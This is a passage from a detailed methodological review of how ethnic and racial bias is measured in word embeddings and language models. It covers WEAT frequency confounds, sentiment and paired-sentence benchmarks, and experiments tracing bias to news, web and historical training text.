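The wrong signs are hard to explain if WEAT measures prejudice, and they make the objection convincing for comparisons between regions. The claim that name frequency explains every relationship goes a little too far. The figure for segregation is −0.12 both with the frequency control and with a set of ordinary controls such as poverty and education, but it is significant only with the ordinary controls. With 214 areas, a relationship can still exist when the result is no longer significant.

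It is less clear how far the objection applies to other data. Each area had only 500,000 tweets of its own, so the vectors for rare names were based on few examples, whereas the Google News vectors were trained on 100 billion words. Van Loon and colleagues cite Wolfe and Caliskan for the claim that rare names have more negative associations, but Wolfe and Caliskan tested other kinds of model and found a strong link in only one of eight tests. In a preprint of their study, Van Loon and colleagues raise other doubts about WEAT, based partly on an experiment in which bias in word vectors had no meaningful correlation with bias in the applications built on them.

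Several of the findings on news do not depend on rare names. "Moroccan" and "Moroccans" occurred 28,066 times in the Dutch newspapers, and "Belgian" and "Belgians" 45,931 times. All four words are common enough for reliable vectors, and Kroon and colleagues' count of articles did not use cosine similarity. The link between Islam and terrorism in the *New York Times* and the negative association of Muslims in Rozado's tests also come from ordinary words. Rarity also cannot easily explain why Swinger and colleagues found "deported" near Hispanic names and "tax evasion" near European ones, although it might draw names towards negative words in general.

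The size of the gap between Black and white first names is the least certain result. Rozado found that Black names had more negative associations than terms for African Americans. The names' rarity could have added to their negative score, or the difference could reflect how newspapers actually use names and group terms. Distinguishing these explanations requires controlling for word frequency.

Van Loon and colleagues recommend two ways to account for name frequency. Researchers who compare many corpora can count the names in each one and include their relative frequency in the statistical model, as Van Loon's team did. Researchers can also use methods that others have developed to train or adjust the vectors so that frequency has less influence on their position.

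With a single corpus such as Google News, a comparison between regions is impossible, but the same idea works name by name. One could fit

*s*(*w*) = *α* + *β* · log *f*(*w*) + *γ* · *g*(*w*)

where *s*(*w*) is the association score of a name, *f*(*w*) is how often it occurs, and *g*(*w*) is 1 for a Black name and 0 for a white one. The coefficient *γ* is then the gap between Black and white names of equal frequency. The estimate is only useful if the lists overlap, with some common Black names and some rare white ones. If every Black name is rarer than every white name, *γ* depends entirely on the assumption that the effect of frequency follows a straight line.

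Controlling for word frequency can also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. If a newspaper seldom names Black people except in crime reports, that editorial choice makes their names both rare and close to words for crime. It helps to count directly what share of the articles that mention a name are about crime. That share doesn't automatically rise when the name is rare, although it becomes unreliable with very few articles.

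## Measuring bias in what language models write and prefer

Because modern language models have no fixed vector for a name, researchers usually test the models' behaviour instead. They have a model continue a sentence, compare the probabilities it gives to two sentences, or ask it to sort words between two groups. These tests are closer to what users see than word vectors are, but the results depend heavily on the setup.

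### A counterfactual test of a news model

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, ran a counterfactual test on a model that had learned from news alone. Working mainly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained it on 14.6 million English news articles, about 40 gigabytes of text. It had 708 million parameters, which was large for its time and is tiny now. The test for countries went as follows:

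1. Write ten sentence openings with a gap for a country, such as "People from … are" and "I saw news about … today, and".
2. Fill the gap in each opening with each of ten countries.
3. Have the model write 1,000 continuations of every opening.
4. Use a sentiment program to score each text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).
5. For each opening, compare the scores for one country with the scores for another.

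The last step needs a way to compare two sets of 1,000 scores. One could choose a cut-off, say 0.5, and compare the share of texts above it, but the answer would depend on the cut-off. The Wasserstein-1 distance averages the difference over every cut-off *τ* from 0 to 1:

W₁ = average over *τ* of | P(*S* > *τ*) − P(*S*′ > *τ*) |

Here *S* and *S*′ are the scores for the two countries. If both countries have the same number of scores, a quicker way to get the same result is to sort both lists, subtract them rank by rank, and average the absolute differences. The table shows this calculation for four invented scores per country.

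| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Country B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.6, so the distance is 0.15. The average scores, 0.50 and 0.35, also differ by 0.15, because A's score is higher at every rank. But the distance can be above zero even when the averages are equal. If every text about A scored 0.5, while half the texts about B scored 0.1 and half 0.9, both averages would be 0.5 and the distance would be 0.4. The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show which country gets the more negative texts.

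Huang and colleagues averaged the distance over all 45 pairs of countries and all ten openings, and concluded that the model had considerable bias. They used three sentiment programs because a program's score can be affected by a word like "Iran". One of the three only counts positive and negative words, so it is less accurate but can't learn to associate a country with either sentiment.

People rated the texts for one pair of countries, with 50 continuations of "Libya is" and 50 of "Iceland is". The distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.291, on a scale that runs to 1. Two samples of 50 from the same source would differ by less than 0.1 on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Since the model was trained only on news, news text is enough to produce a gap of this kind.

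Huang and colleagues first tried a long list of countries and kept the ten with the most positive or most negative continuations: Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Iraq, Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. The average for these ten therefore overstates the gap between two countries picked at random.

The openings also differ in what they test. "Libya is" is about the country, and a model trained on text about Libya's civil war may continue it with accurate bad news. "People from Libya are" and "My friend from Libya told me that" are about individuals, so a hostile continuation is harder to defend. Because the score averages all ten openings, it doesn't show how much of the bias is about people.

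The study gives no result for ethnicity within a country. It tested 34 common American first names, including Jamal and Malik, but compared them by gender, with 17 men's names and 17 women's.

Huang and colleagues also tested a smaller model that they had trained on about 28,500 Wikipedia articles, and the largest GPT-2, which had learned from web pages. GPT-2 had larger distances than the other two in most comparisons, which covered countries, occupations and names. They suggest that its web text may be the reason. GPT-2 also had twice as many parameters as the news model and about six times as many as the Wikipedia model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text. It does give some reason to doubt that news is the most biased source. (The study's main purpose was to try out a training method that narrows these gaps.)

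### How paired-sentence benchmarks work

Paired-sentence benchmarks such as StereoSet compare the probabilities a model assigns to two existing sentences, so they need no generated text or sentiment program. In *AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025), for example, one sentence describes Igbo people as business-oriented and the other as not business-oriented. The program adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence has the higher total, so 50% means no preference overall.

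Length can distort this score. Every extra token lowers the total, so a sentence with an added "not" starts at a disadvantage whatever it says about Igbo people. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, therefore used the average log probability per token, written ℓ, and calculated a graded score as well as counting wins:

score = e^ℓ(stereotyped) / ( e^ℓ(stereotyped) + e^ℓ(opposite) )

If the averages are −3.0 and −3.2, the score is 0.55, a slight lean toward the stereotype, but the pair still counts as a full win for it. Kumar found that across ten open models, the stereotyped version won 63% of the English items, while the graded score averaged only 0.536. A high percentage of wins can therefore come from many small preferences.

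*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues that Kumar cites, found that many items in these benchmarks do not clearly express a stereotype. An item from a Nepali test set by Pandey and Chhetri (2026) has this fault. One sentence states that Dalits, the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste order, are not allowed to enter temples, and the other states that temples welcome all castes. A model might favour the first because its training text included reports of discrimination against Dalits, so favouring it does not necessarily show prejudice against them.

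Small changes in wording also affect the results more than they should. Kumar reworded the English items without changing their meaning, for instance by translating them into Finnish and back. The models made the same choice for both versions only 65 to 74% of the time, compared with the 50 to 53% expected if the choices were unrelated. The average score hardly changed because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. So the average over a few hundred items can be fairly stable even when the result for a single stereotype changes with the wording.

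Programming errors can hide a bias. In one public release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, but programmers can easily assume it marks the stereotype. When Kumar deliberately made this mistake and a similar one in another benchmark, the average English score fell to 0.49, which would suggest that the models slightly disfavour stereotypes.

### Tests in other languages and regions

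Auditors often translate an English benchmark and compare the scores. Kumar did this in seven languages, using 362 English items, of which 107 concerned race, ethnicity or nationality. The stereotyped version was preferred less often in every other language than in English. The rate was 57% in Spanish and French, 54% in Hindi and 51% in Swahili. These percentages cover all the items, including those on gender, age and religion.

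Kumar's item-by-item comparison doesn't show that the models are fairer in Swahili. A model's score for an English item correlated at 0.48 with its score for the reworded English version, but at only 0.23 with its score for the translation. In most languages the scores were about as far from 0.5 as in English, but the models favoured different sentences. If a model scores 0.7 on two items and 0.3 on two others, its average is 0.5 even though it has a clear preference on all four.

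Kumar had the Hindi items reworded in Hindi, and scores on the two versions correlated at 0.84, so these preferences were not just noise. The models may associate different traits with a group in Hindi, or the translation may have changed what the item tests. Some translations did change it. The name Ebony became the word for a kind of wood, and "African American" became "African". But the average fell nearly as much among the translations that kept the contrast intact.

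Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoided translated sentences by collecting 12,000 posts that Reddit users had written in English, Spanish, French or German. A quarter of them were in each language, and a third of those concerned Black and White people. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, had to choose between the stereotyped version of a sentence and one that named the other group. Each model answered ten times. If *X* of the ten answers are stereotyped, the item's score is

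*B* = | *X* − 5 | / 5

A model scores 1 if all ten of its answers are stereotyped or if all ten are anti-stereotyped. *B* therefore measures how consistently a model chooses one side, and a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model favours the stereotype. Choosing each answer by coin toss would give an average score of 0.246. The table shows the average scores for race.

| Language of the posts | Three open-weight models | Three commercial models |
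|---|---|---|
| English | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| German | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The commercial models score below the coin toss in every language, which means their answers were split more evenly than random choices would be. They may tend to pick the first option regardless of its content. Because Sun alternated the order of the options, a model that did this would split its answers evenly and score near 0. A low score can therefore reflect how a model responds to the answer format as easily as it reflects fairness.

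All six models had their lowest race scores in English and their highest in German. The German posts are different texts on different topics, so the higher German scores are not evidence that the models are more prejudiced in German. Within English, the race score was higher for posts from Australian forums (0.263) than for posts from Canadian ones (0.227), and the same caution applies to this difference.

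Researchers who translate or collect posts still choose the stereotypes themselves. For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux and colleagues asked 107 volunteers from Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal which stereotypes they knew. The team collected 1,163 stereotypes, 184 of them about ethnic groups, such as the Luo being proud or the Kikuyu money-driven. American benchmarks contain no stereotypes of this kind. The team then tested eleven open models released between 2019 and 2024. Nine significantly favoured the stereotyped sentences, in 63 to 78% of pairs. The two that did not were specialist models for finance and biomedicine.

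Most of that preference came from stereotypes about age and profession, while stereotypes about ethnic groups appeared less consistently. A score near 50% could mean that the models treat the Luo and the Igbo fairly, or that their training text included too little about these peoples for them to learn the local stereotypes. Ahn and Oh could not test BERT on the Navajo for a similar reason.

### Biases that direct questions miss

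Paired-sentence tests require access to the model's probabilities, which Le Beux and colleagues could not get for commercial chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude. Researchers can question a chatbot instead, but post-training teaches it to avoid openly biased answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). Some BBQ questions ask about two people when the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model could guess from a stereotype. On these questions, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked the information.

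Bai and colleagues then tried a less direct task. They gave the model a shuffled list of pleasant and unpleasant words and told it to write either "black" or "white" after each. The score is

bias = share of unpleasant words paired with "black" + share of pleasant words paired with "white" − 1

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With six of the eight unpleasant words and five of the eight pleasant ones, the score would be 0.75 + 0.625 − 1 = 0.375. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each group received. The paper's worked example uses the version above.)

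Researchers ran word-association tests for 21 stereotypes on eight chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found significant bias for 19. The bias was strongest for race, particularly when the task linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons. It was smaller for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

This difference matters because "black" and "white" are also colours. English speakers use "black" for mourning and bad moods, so a model might pair it with "tragic" without any reference to people. Personal names do not have this problem, and they gave weaker results. GPT-4's perfect score is therefore poor evidence of the size of its racial bias, although the results for African and Arab names and for guilt are harder to explain by colour associations.

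The format also gives neither models nor people a neutral option. They must write "black" or "white" after a word such as "agony", so a slight lean repeated for every word produces an extreme score. Bai and colleagues reply that the scores help predict other behaviour. They had GPT-4 complete the word task and then make a related decision, such as which of two children should draw a "painful" picture and which a "joyful" one. With each one-point rise in the bias score, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in response to a single prompt, so its word list could have influenced the decision.

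The test is related to WEAT but measures something different. Bai and colleagues computed WEAT scores from two of OpenAI's embedding models because GPT-4's own embeddings were not available. These scores correlated with GPT-4's word-task scores at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype.

Many newer chatbots write out intermediate steps, which developers call reasoning, before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word task with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes, five of them about race or a related subject such as skin tone. The table shows the average bias score across all 15.

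| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two different models. The link between race and guilt weakened most, while the one about skin tone hardly changed. Apsel and Jones suggest that "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, whereas the link between Black people and guilt is a widely recognised stereotype.

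A second experiment suggests that reasoning does not remove associations in general. Words like "cause" are neutral in meaning but tend to appear near bad things, such as damage and illness, and words like "restore" near good ones. The models reproduced these associations in the word task, and reasoning did not weaken them. Apsel and Jones think that reasoning may bring in values from post-training, which cover racial stereotypes but not words like "cause". If so, the racial association is still in the model and could reappear in a task that doesn't resemble a test of prejudice.

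Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to measure the amount of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. They told a model to sort European American names as pleasant and African American names as unpleasant, or the other way round, and then gave it one name to sort. They counted the tokens it wrote before answering, whereas the original test measures response times.

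Three of the ten tests used such names. In all three, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations more when the instructions reversed the stereotype. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B also wrote more in all three, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so in two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead wrote about 47 to 58 tokens more when the instructions followed the stereotype.

Token counts respond to ordinary associations, since all five models wrote more when they had to sort insects as pleasant. But the counts are hard to interpret because a model may also spend tokens reasoning about whether to follow an offensive instruction. Bias was a theme in 88% of Claude's reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. This does not fully explain Claude's reversed result, because Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test more often when the instructions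 went against the stereotype, yet wrote less in those cases.

Claude refused 21% of all the tasks and o3-mini refused 6%, almost always in the race tests. Of Claude's refusals, 84% came when the instructions followed the stereotype, while 85% of o3-mini's came when the instructions reversed it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis because they were longer than other replies. Including them raised o3-mini's race effects to between 0.78 and 0.82.

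In the Nepali test, Pandey and Chhetri compared how models rate stereotypes with what they write. Seven models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, rated their agreement with the sentences in more than 2,400 English pairs about gender, ethnic groups, caste and religion. They agreed more with the stereotyped sentence in 36 to 43% of pairs, depending on the settings. The models also continued the first six words of each stereotyped sentence, and about 74% of the continuations counted as stereotyped. Ethnic stereotypes had the lowest rate of agreement but one of the highest rates in the continuations.

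The results of Bai and colleagues make the contrast plausible, but the 74% figure is not reliable. According to the paper, a continuation counted as stereotyped only if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence was above 0.7. The average similarity was about 0.22. If 74% of the continuations had passed the threshold, the average would have been at least 0.52, so the actual rule must have been different. The method also compares words rather than meanings, and a continuation that rejects a stereotype can share most of its words with one that repeats it.

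### Why benchmarks rank models differently

Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently for bias, even when they score the same answers. Suppose models P and Q each answer four questions ten times, and P gives a larger share of stereotyped answers. Q can still look much more biased under Sun's score.

| | Stereotyped answers out of ten, by question | Share stereotyped | Average *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
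| Model P | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Model Q | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 50% | 1.0 |

Neither ranking is wrong. P slightly favors the stereotype for every group. Q always favors the stereotype for two groups and always contradicts it for the other two, so people in the first two groups would have good reason to object.

Test settings can also change how models rank for bias. In Apsel and Jones's word task, Claude had the highest bias score of the four models without reasoning and the second lowest with it, so whether Claude appeared more biased than Gemini depended on the setting. The treatment of refusals can also change the ranking, because a model that declines the most offensive questions is scored only on the milder ones.

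Results also depend on which groups a test covers. A developer may remove American stereotypes about Black people from a model but leave those about the Igbo, so the model could do well on StereoSet and badly on *AfriStereo*. Some benchmarks measure little about race. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that RedditBias, a well-known set of forum comments, is unsuitable for assessing racial fairness unless researchers add search terms and collect the comments again.

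Some differences in rank are noise. In Kumar's study, the ten models' average English scores were all between 0.521 and 0.552. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest score in English and the second lowest in Swahili, on translations of the same items. Kumar estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.02 between a model's scores in two languages would take about 850 items per language, but the study's sample from StereoSet had 50 items on race.

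## Which training text produces the bias

To find out which text caused a bias, a researcher has to change the corpus and check whether the bias changes too. Ideally, the researcher would compare two models with the same design and amount of training, one trained on news and the other on something else. Training a language model is expensive, so most experiments of this kind use small models or word vectors.

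### Tracing a bias to single articles

The smallest useful change to a corpus is to remove one article. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out how much each article adds to a WEAT effect size *B*. They define an article's contribution as

Δ*B* = *B*(whole corpus) − *B*(corpus without the article)

A positive value means that the article increases the bias. Their larger corpus held 1,412,846 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Training new vectors after removing each one would take far too long, so they estimated the result with an influence function, which predicts how a fitted value will shift when one piece of data is removed.

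Suppose, as a simple example, that 100 articles each supply a number, the average is 0.50, and one article's number is 0.90. The influence function predicts that dropping this article will change the average by (0.50 − 0.90)/100, to 0.4960. Recalculating from the other 99 articles gives 0.49596. The estimate is slightly off, but it uses the old average instead of going back to those 99 articles.

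GloVe chooses vectors that minimise the error in reproducing its co-occurrence table, and at the minimum the slope of this error is zero. Removing an article changes some of the counts, so the error now slopes at the old vector. The slope and the curvature together indicate roughly where the new minimum lies:

new **w** ≈ old **w** − (new slope) / (curvature)

For a vector of 200 numbers, the curvature is a table of 200 by 200 numbers, and the division becomes a multiplication by the inverse of that table. Brunet and colleagues kept this manageable by treating all the neighbour vectors and extra numbers in GloVe as fixed, which lets them solve for each word separately. The procedure then runs as follows:

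1. Train vectors on the whole corpus and compute the WEAT effect size.
2. Subtract one article's co-occurrences from the table of counts.
3. Estimate new vectors for the test words that occur in the article.
4. Compute the effect size again, restore the counts and move on to the next article.

Brunet and colleagues checked these estimates by removing groups of articles, from 100 to 10,000 at a time in the *Times*, and training five new sets of vectors after each removal. They could not check articles one at a time, because the effect size varies even between training runs on identical text. They repeated the test with smaller groups from a Simple English Wikipedia corpus of 29,344 articles. The predicted and actual effect sizes agreed closely, with *r*² between 0.986 and 0.997 for the four combinations of corpus and bias.

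Each of those four figures comes from ten groups that the method had picked as extreme, so they are weak evidence of its precision for an ordinary article. A comparison with random groups is more reassuring. Removing the articles the method chose significantly changed the bias in 38 of 40 cases, while removing random articles did so in 2 of 36.

Removing 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the *Times* corpus, reversed its association of men with science and women with the arts. The articles that added most to this bias were mainly about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries of astronomers. The articles that reduced it included interviews with women doctors and scientists, and a report on unequal pay and recognition in astronomy. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related ones, so a keyword search would have missed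 them.

Brunet and colleagues tested two associations, this one and the association of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones. Neither concerns ethnicity. The study shows that researchers can trace a bias in word vectors to particular news articles, but it does not identify which articles link Black or Arab names with crime.

One of its results does bear on ethnic names. Removing articles shifted the positions of rarer test words further, and word frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in these shifts. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. If a WEAT list includes a rare Chechen or Somali name, a handful of articles about one trial could similarly determine much of the score. Deleting those articles might then remove the measured bias without changing the newspaper's other coverage of Chechens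 or Somalis.

### Web pages, Wikipedia and news in Indonesian

In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) came close to the ideal experiment. They reset IndoBERT, a small BERT-type model for Indonesian, to random parameters and trained it on one kind of text at a time. They trained each version with the same settings for 500,000 steps. The web text came from CC-100, a web-crawl collection, and the news came from the Indonesian site Liputan6.

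The researchers tested each version on a benchmark of 544 Indonesian sentence pairs. In one pair, one sentence describes Sundanese people as known for being friendly in everyday dealings, and the other describes them as known for being stiff. Three of the researchers wrote the pairs, and five native speakers judged whether each pair reflected a stereotype that Indonesians would recognise.

| Training text | Stereotype preferred | Approximate number of pairs |
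|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 58.5% | 318 |
| Wikipedia | 55.5% | 302 |
| News | 54.6% | 297 |

The news model had the lowest score. Hanif and colleagues suggest that web text is worse because nobody reviews it before publication, whereas editors check encyclopedia articles and news. That is plausible, but the web and news models differ by only about 21 pairs, and the Wikipedia and news models differ by about five.

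A score based on 544 pairs has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the web and news scores came from separate sets of pairs, the gap of 3.9 points would have a margin of error of about 5.9 points, so it could easily be chance. But both models judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise. What matters then is how many pairs they judged differently. With *D* such pairs, the usual test statistic is

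*z* = 21 / √*D*

The gap is significant at the 5% level (*z* > 1.96) only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 115 pairs. Models that chose independently would disagree on about 268. Hanif and colleagues report neither the number of disagreements nor any error bars, so the gap may or may not be significant.

They also trained only one model on each corpus, and results vary by chance from one training run to another. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a Pythia model trained on the same text with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the text. The models' overall scores on CrowS-Pairs ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, a range as wide as the gap between web and news in Indonesian. The range comes from another benchmark, and two of the ten runs picked at random would usually differ by less, but it shows why one run per corpus is weak evidence.

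The Indonesian pairs also cover more than ethnicity. Only 46 concern ethnic groups, while 53 concern people's region of origin and 25 concern religion. Another 214 concern occupation and education, including one about whether YouTubers earn a lot. The news model could therefore have a lower overall score without being fairer to ethnic groups. Scoring the 46 ethnic pairs separately would not settle whether it is fairer, because the margin of error would be about 14 points.

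The amount of distinct text probably differed as well. Every model trained on 32 million passages (500,000 steps of 64 passages each). The Liputan6 collection contains 215,827 articles, so if each article filled one passage, the news model trained on every article about 150 times. A model trained repeatedly on one website's reports may score closer to 50% because many of the stereotypes never appear in its training text, whatever the quality of the reporting.

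Other results from the same study suggest that a model can seem fair because it hasn't learned the stereotypes. Sailor2, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that was trained further on South-East Asian text, preferred the stereotype more often than Qwen2.5 did, by 6.1 points on average across four Indonesian languages. When Hanif and colleagues replaced a fifth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text with Wikipedia articles in Javanese and Sundanese, the small model's scores also rose in every language they tested. People who speak a language know its stereotypes and sometimes write them down. Since many of these stereotypes are flattering, such as the idea that Sundanese people are friendly, a higher score doesn't always mean more hostility.

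Even with these weaknesses, the experiment doesn't support the idea that news is unusually harmful. The news model had the lowest bias score of the three, and it should have had a clearly higher one if news text produced far more bias than web pages or an encyclopedia.

### Twenty-five data recipes

Developers usually adjust the proportions and filters of their training text rather than choosing between a corpus of news and one of web pages. Yahia and colleagues tested such adjustments on 25 models of about one billion parameters. All had the same design and learned from 100 billion tokens, but each used a different data recipe. None of the recipes isolates news, so the comparison can show how much the choice of text matters in general but not what news contributes.

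Removing Reddit from the public corpus Dolma hardly changed the overall preference for stereotypes, although informal posts that no editor checks might seem a likely source of bias. The preference went from 56.2% to 56.3% on CrowS-Pairs and from 61.0% to 60.4% on StereoSet. The scores for race moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, so a developer who used only one could conclude that Reddit makes a model more or less racist, depending on the benchmark.

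Yahia and colleagues also mixed Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, in several proportions.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

On StereoSet, the scores go up and down with no clear pattern, and the 75% mixture scores higher than either corpus alone. On CrowS-Pairs, the score rises at every step, although the middle steps differ by only one pair. Five unrelated scores would rise or fall at every step by chance about once in 60 tries. The total rise is only three points, and the margins of error for the two end points overlap, so finding out whether the rise is real would require repeating the comparison with other seeds.

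The ten Pythia models trained on identical text serve as a baseline for all 25 recipes. The table compares the standard deviations of the scores, in percentage points.

| Score | Ten seeds, same text | 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, race or colour | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nationality | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 1.74 | 2.93 |
| StereoSet, race | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| StereoSet, religion | 2.74 | 2.70 |

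For race and nationality on CrowS-Pairs, changing the recipe moved the score about as much as changing the random seed. The Pythia models had fewer than half as many parameters, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, when one recipe's race score is two points above another's, the seed is a likely explanation as well as the text. On StereoSet, which has nearly twice as many pairs on race, scores varied more between recipes than between seeds.

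The text may still matter. The recipes may have been too similar to produce large differences, since most of them draw heavily on the same kind of web pages, and a stereotype that is common on the web will remain in the corpus when a developer removes one source. Yahia and colleagues also found that models prefer the stereotypes whose words co-occur in the corpus, which suggests that the text has an effect.

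Filtering for educational text did make a clear difference. Keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, and the margins of error do not overlap. The StereoSet score fell by two points, which is within its margin of error. A looser filter that kept 10% also lowered both scores. Filtering for general quality with another classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another. The educational filter presumably discards a lot of news along with advertising, gossip and forum posts, and the scores don't show which of these mattered.

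### Newspapers with different politics

Bias differs greatly between news outlets. Dutch popular papers, for example, put more negative words near "Moroccan" than the quality papers did. Political differences between outlets could have a similar effect, but word vectors are poorly suited to ranking outlets by bias. In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) collected 500,000 articles from US online news outlets across the political spectrum. They reviewed the psychological literature to establish which social biases the articles should contain, trained several kinds of word vectors on the articles and measured bias with WEAT. The results from standard vectors did not match the literature well. Methods designed for small corpora and rare words matched it better, but not fully.

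If one outlet has a lower WEAT score than another, that is weak evidence that its articles are less prejudiced, especially if one outlet mentions the group more often than the other.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pre-training of existing models, including RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text. They trained separate versions on news and on Reddit posts. The models' answers to political statements tended to shift towards the politics of the new text. The researchers then trained the models to detect hate speech. Models trained on left-leaning text were somewhat better at detecting hate speech against groups such as Black people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people and men.

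This experiment is stronger evidence that training text causes bias than a corpus audit is, because models with the same starting point treated ethnic groups differently after training on different text. However, it measured how well the models recognise insults, which is a different skill from avoiding stereotypes. A model can learn from an article that readers regard a phrase as racist and also learn the stereotype behind it.

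The result gives some weight to the concern that neutral outlets block crawlers more often than partisan ones do. If a developer replaces the blocked articles with partisan news, the model's treatment of ethnic groups may change even if the total amount of news in the corpus stays the same.

### Arabic text and old Polish periodicals

Curated text can also be biased. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tested models on 628 Arabic prompts with names, foods, places and other items from Arab and Western culture. The models tended to favour Western items even where the context called for Arab ones, and they stereotyped Arab characters in stories. The researchers also examined six Arabic training corpora and concluded that Wikipedia, which many developers use, may not be well suited to building culturally aware systems unless developers adjust it first.

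An encyclopedia may rarely insult Arabs and still contain less about everyday Arab life than a local newspaper. A test for hostile associations would not detect that gap. So training a model on Wikipedia instead of news could improve its score on one test of ethnic bias and worsen it on another.

Training on historical text can rule out the modern internet as a source of the bias. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918 and trained three language models on them from scratch, the largest with 349 million parameters. Periodical issues make up 94.2% of the scanned documents and 81.2% of their text. The rest of the scanned text is mostly books, and a library of literary works adds less than 1% to the corpus. Kocur tried to exclude anything published after 1918, and only a small amount of later text remained.

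Kocur warns that the models reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. The models learned these from printed text, most of it from periodicals, rather than from users of Reddit or other websites. But Kocur did not train a separate model on books from the same years, so the result doesn't show that periodicals were more antisemitic than novels or histories. Periodicals also include more than daily news, and the warning gives no measure of how often the models produce such statements.

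The language of the corpus also affects whose writing the models learn from. A collection of Polish text leaves out newspapers in Yiddish, a language many Polish Jews read and wrote. Much of what the models learned about Jews was probably written by other people, as with C4's text about Nigerians.

Kocur checked 20 passages from the corpus by hand, each about 400 characters long, to measure scanning errors. The sample therefore can't show how often the periodicals expressed prejudice. Eleven passages were readable, with only 0.68% of their characters wrong. The other nine were too garbled to correct. In some, the scanning software had interleaved two columns line by line or inserted a fragment of a neighbouring article, which affects the associations between words.

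A language model trained on a damaged page can learn an association that no journalist wrote. If a report of a robbery ran beside a notice from a synagogue, mixing the columns would put "synagogue" next to "robbery". These mix-ups should mostly cancel out over many pages, because a synagogue notice can appear beside any kind of story, but they could still affect a rare name that occurs on only a few pages. Newspaper archives are especially prone to this problem because their columns are narrow.

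### What would replace the news

Whether removing news would reduce a bias depends on the text that remains. Let *s* be the share of the passages naming a group that come from news, *n* the share of those news passages that are about crime, and *r* the crime share in all the other passages. The crime share across the whole corpus is then

*c* = *s* · *n* + (1 − *s*) · *r*

Without news, it becomes *r*. The table works this out for three imaginary groups.

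| News share of passages naming the group | Crime share in news | Crime share elsewhere | Whole corpus | After removing news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 8% | 8.6% | 8% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% | 15.2% | 8% |
| 60% | 20% | 30% | 24% | 30% |

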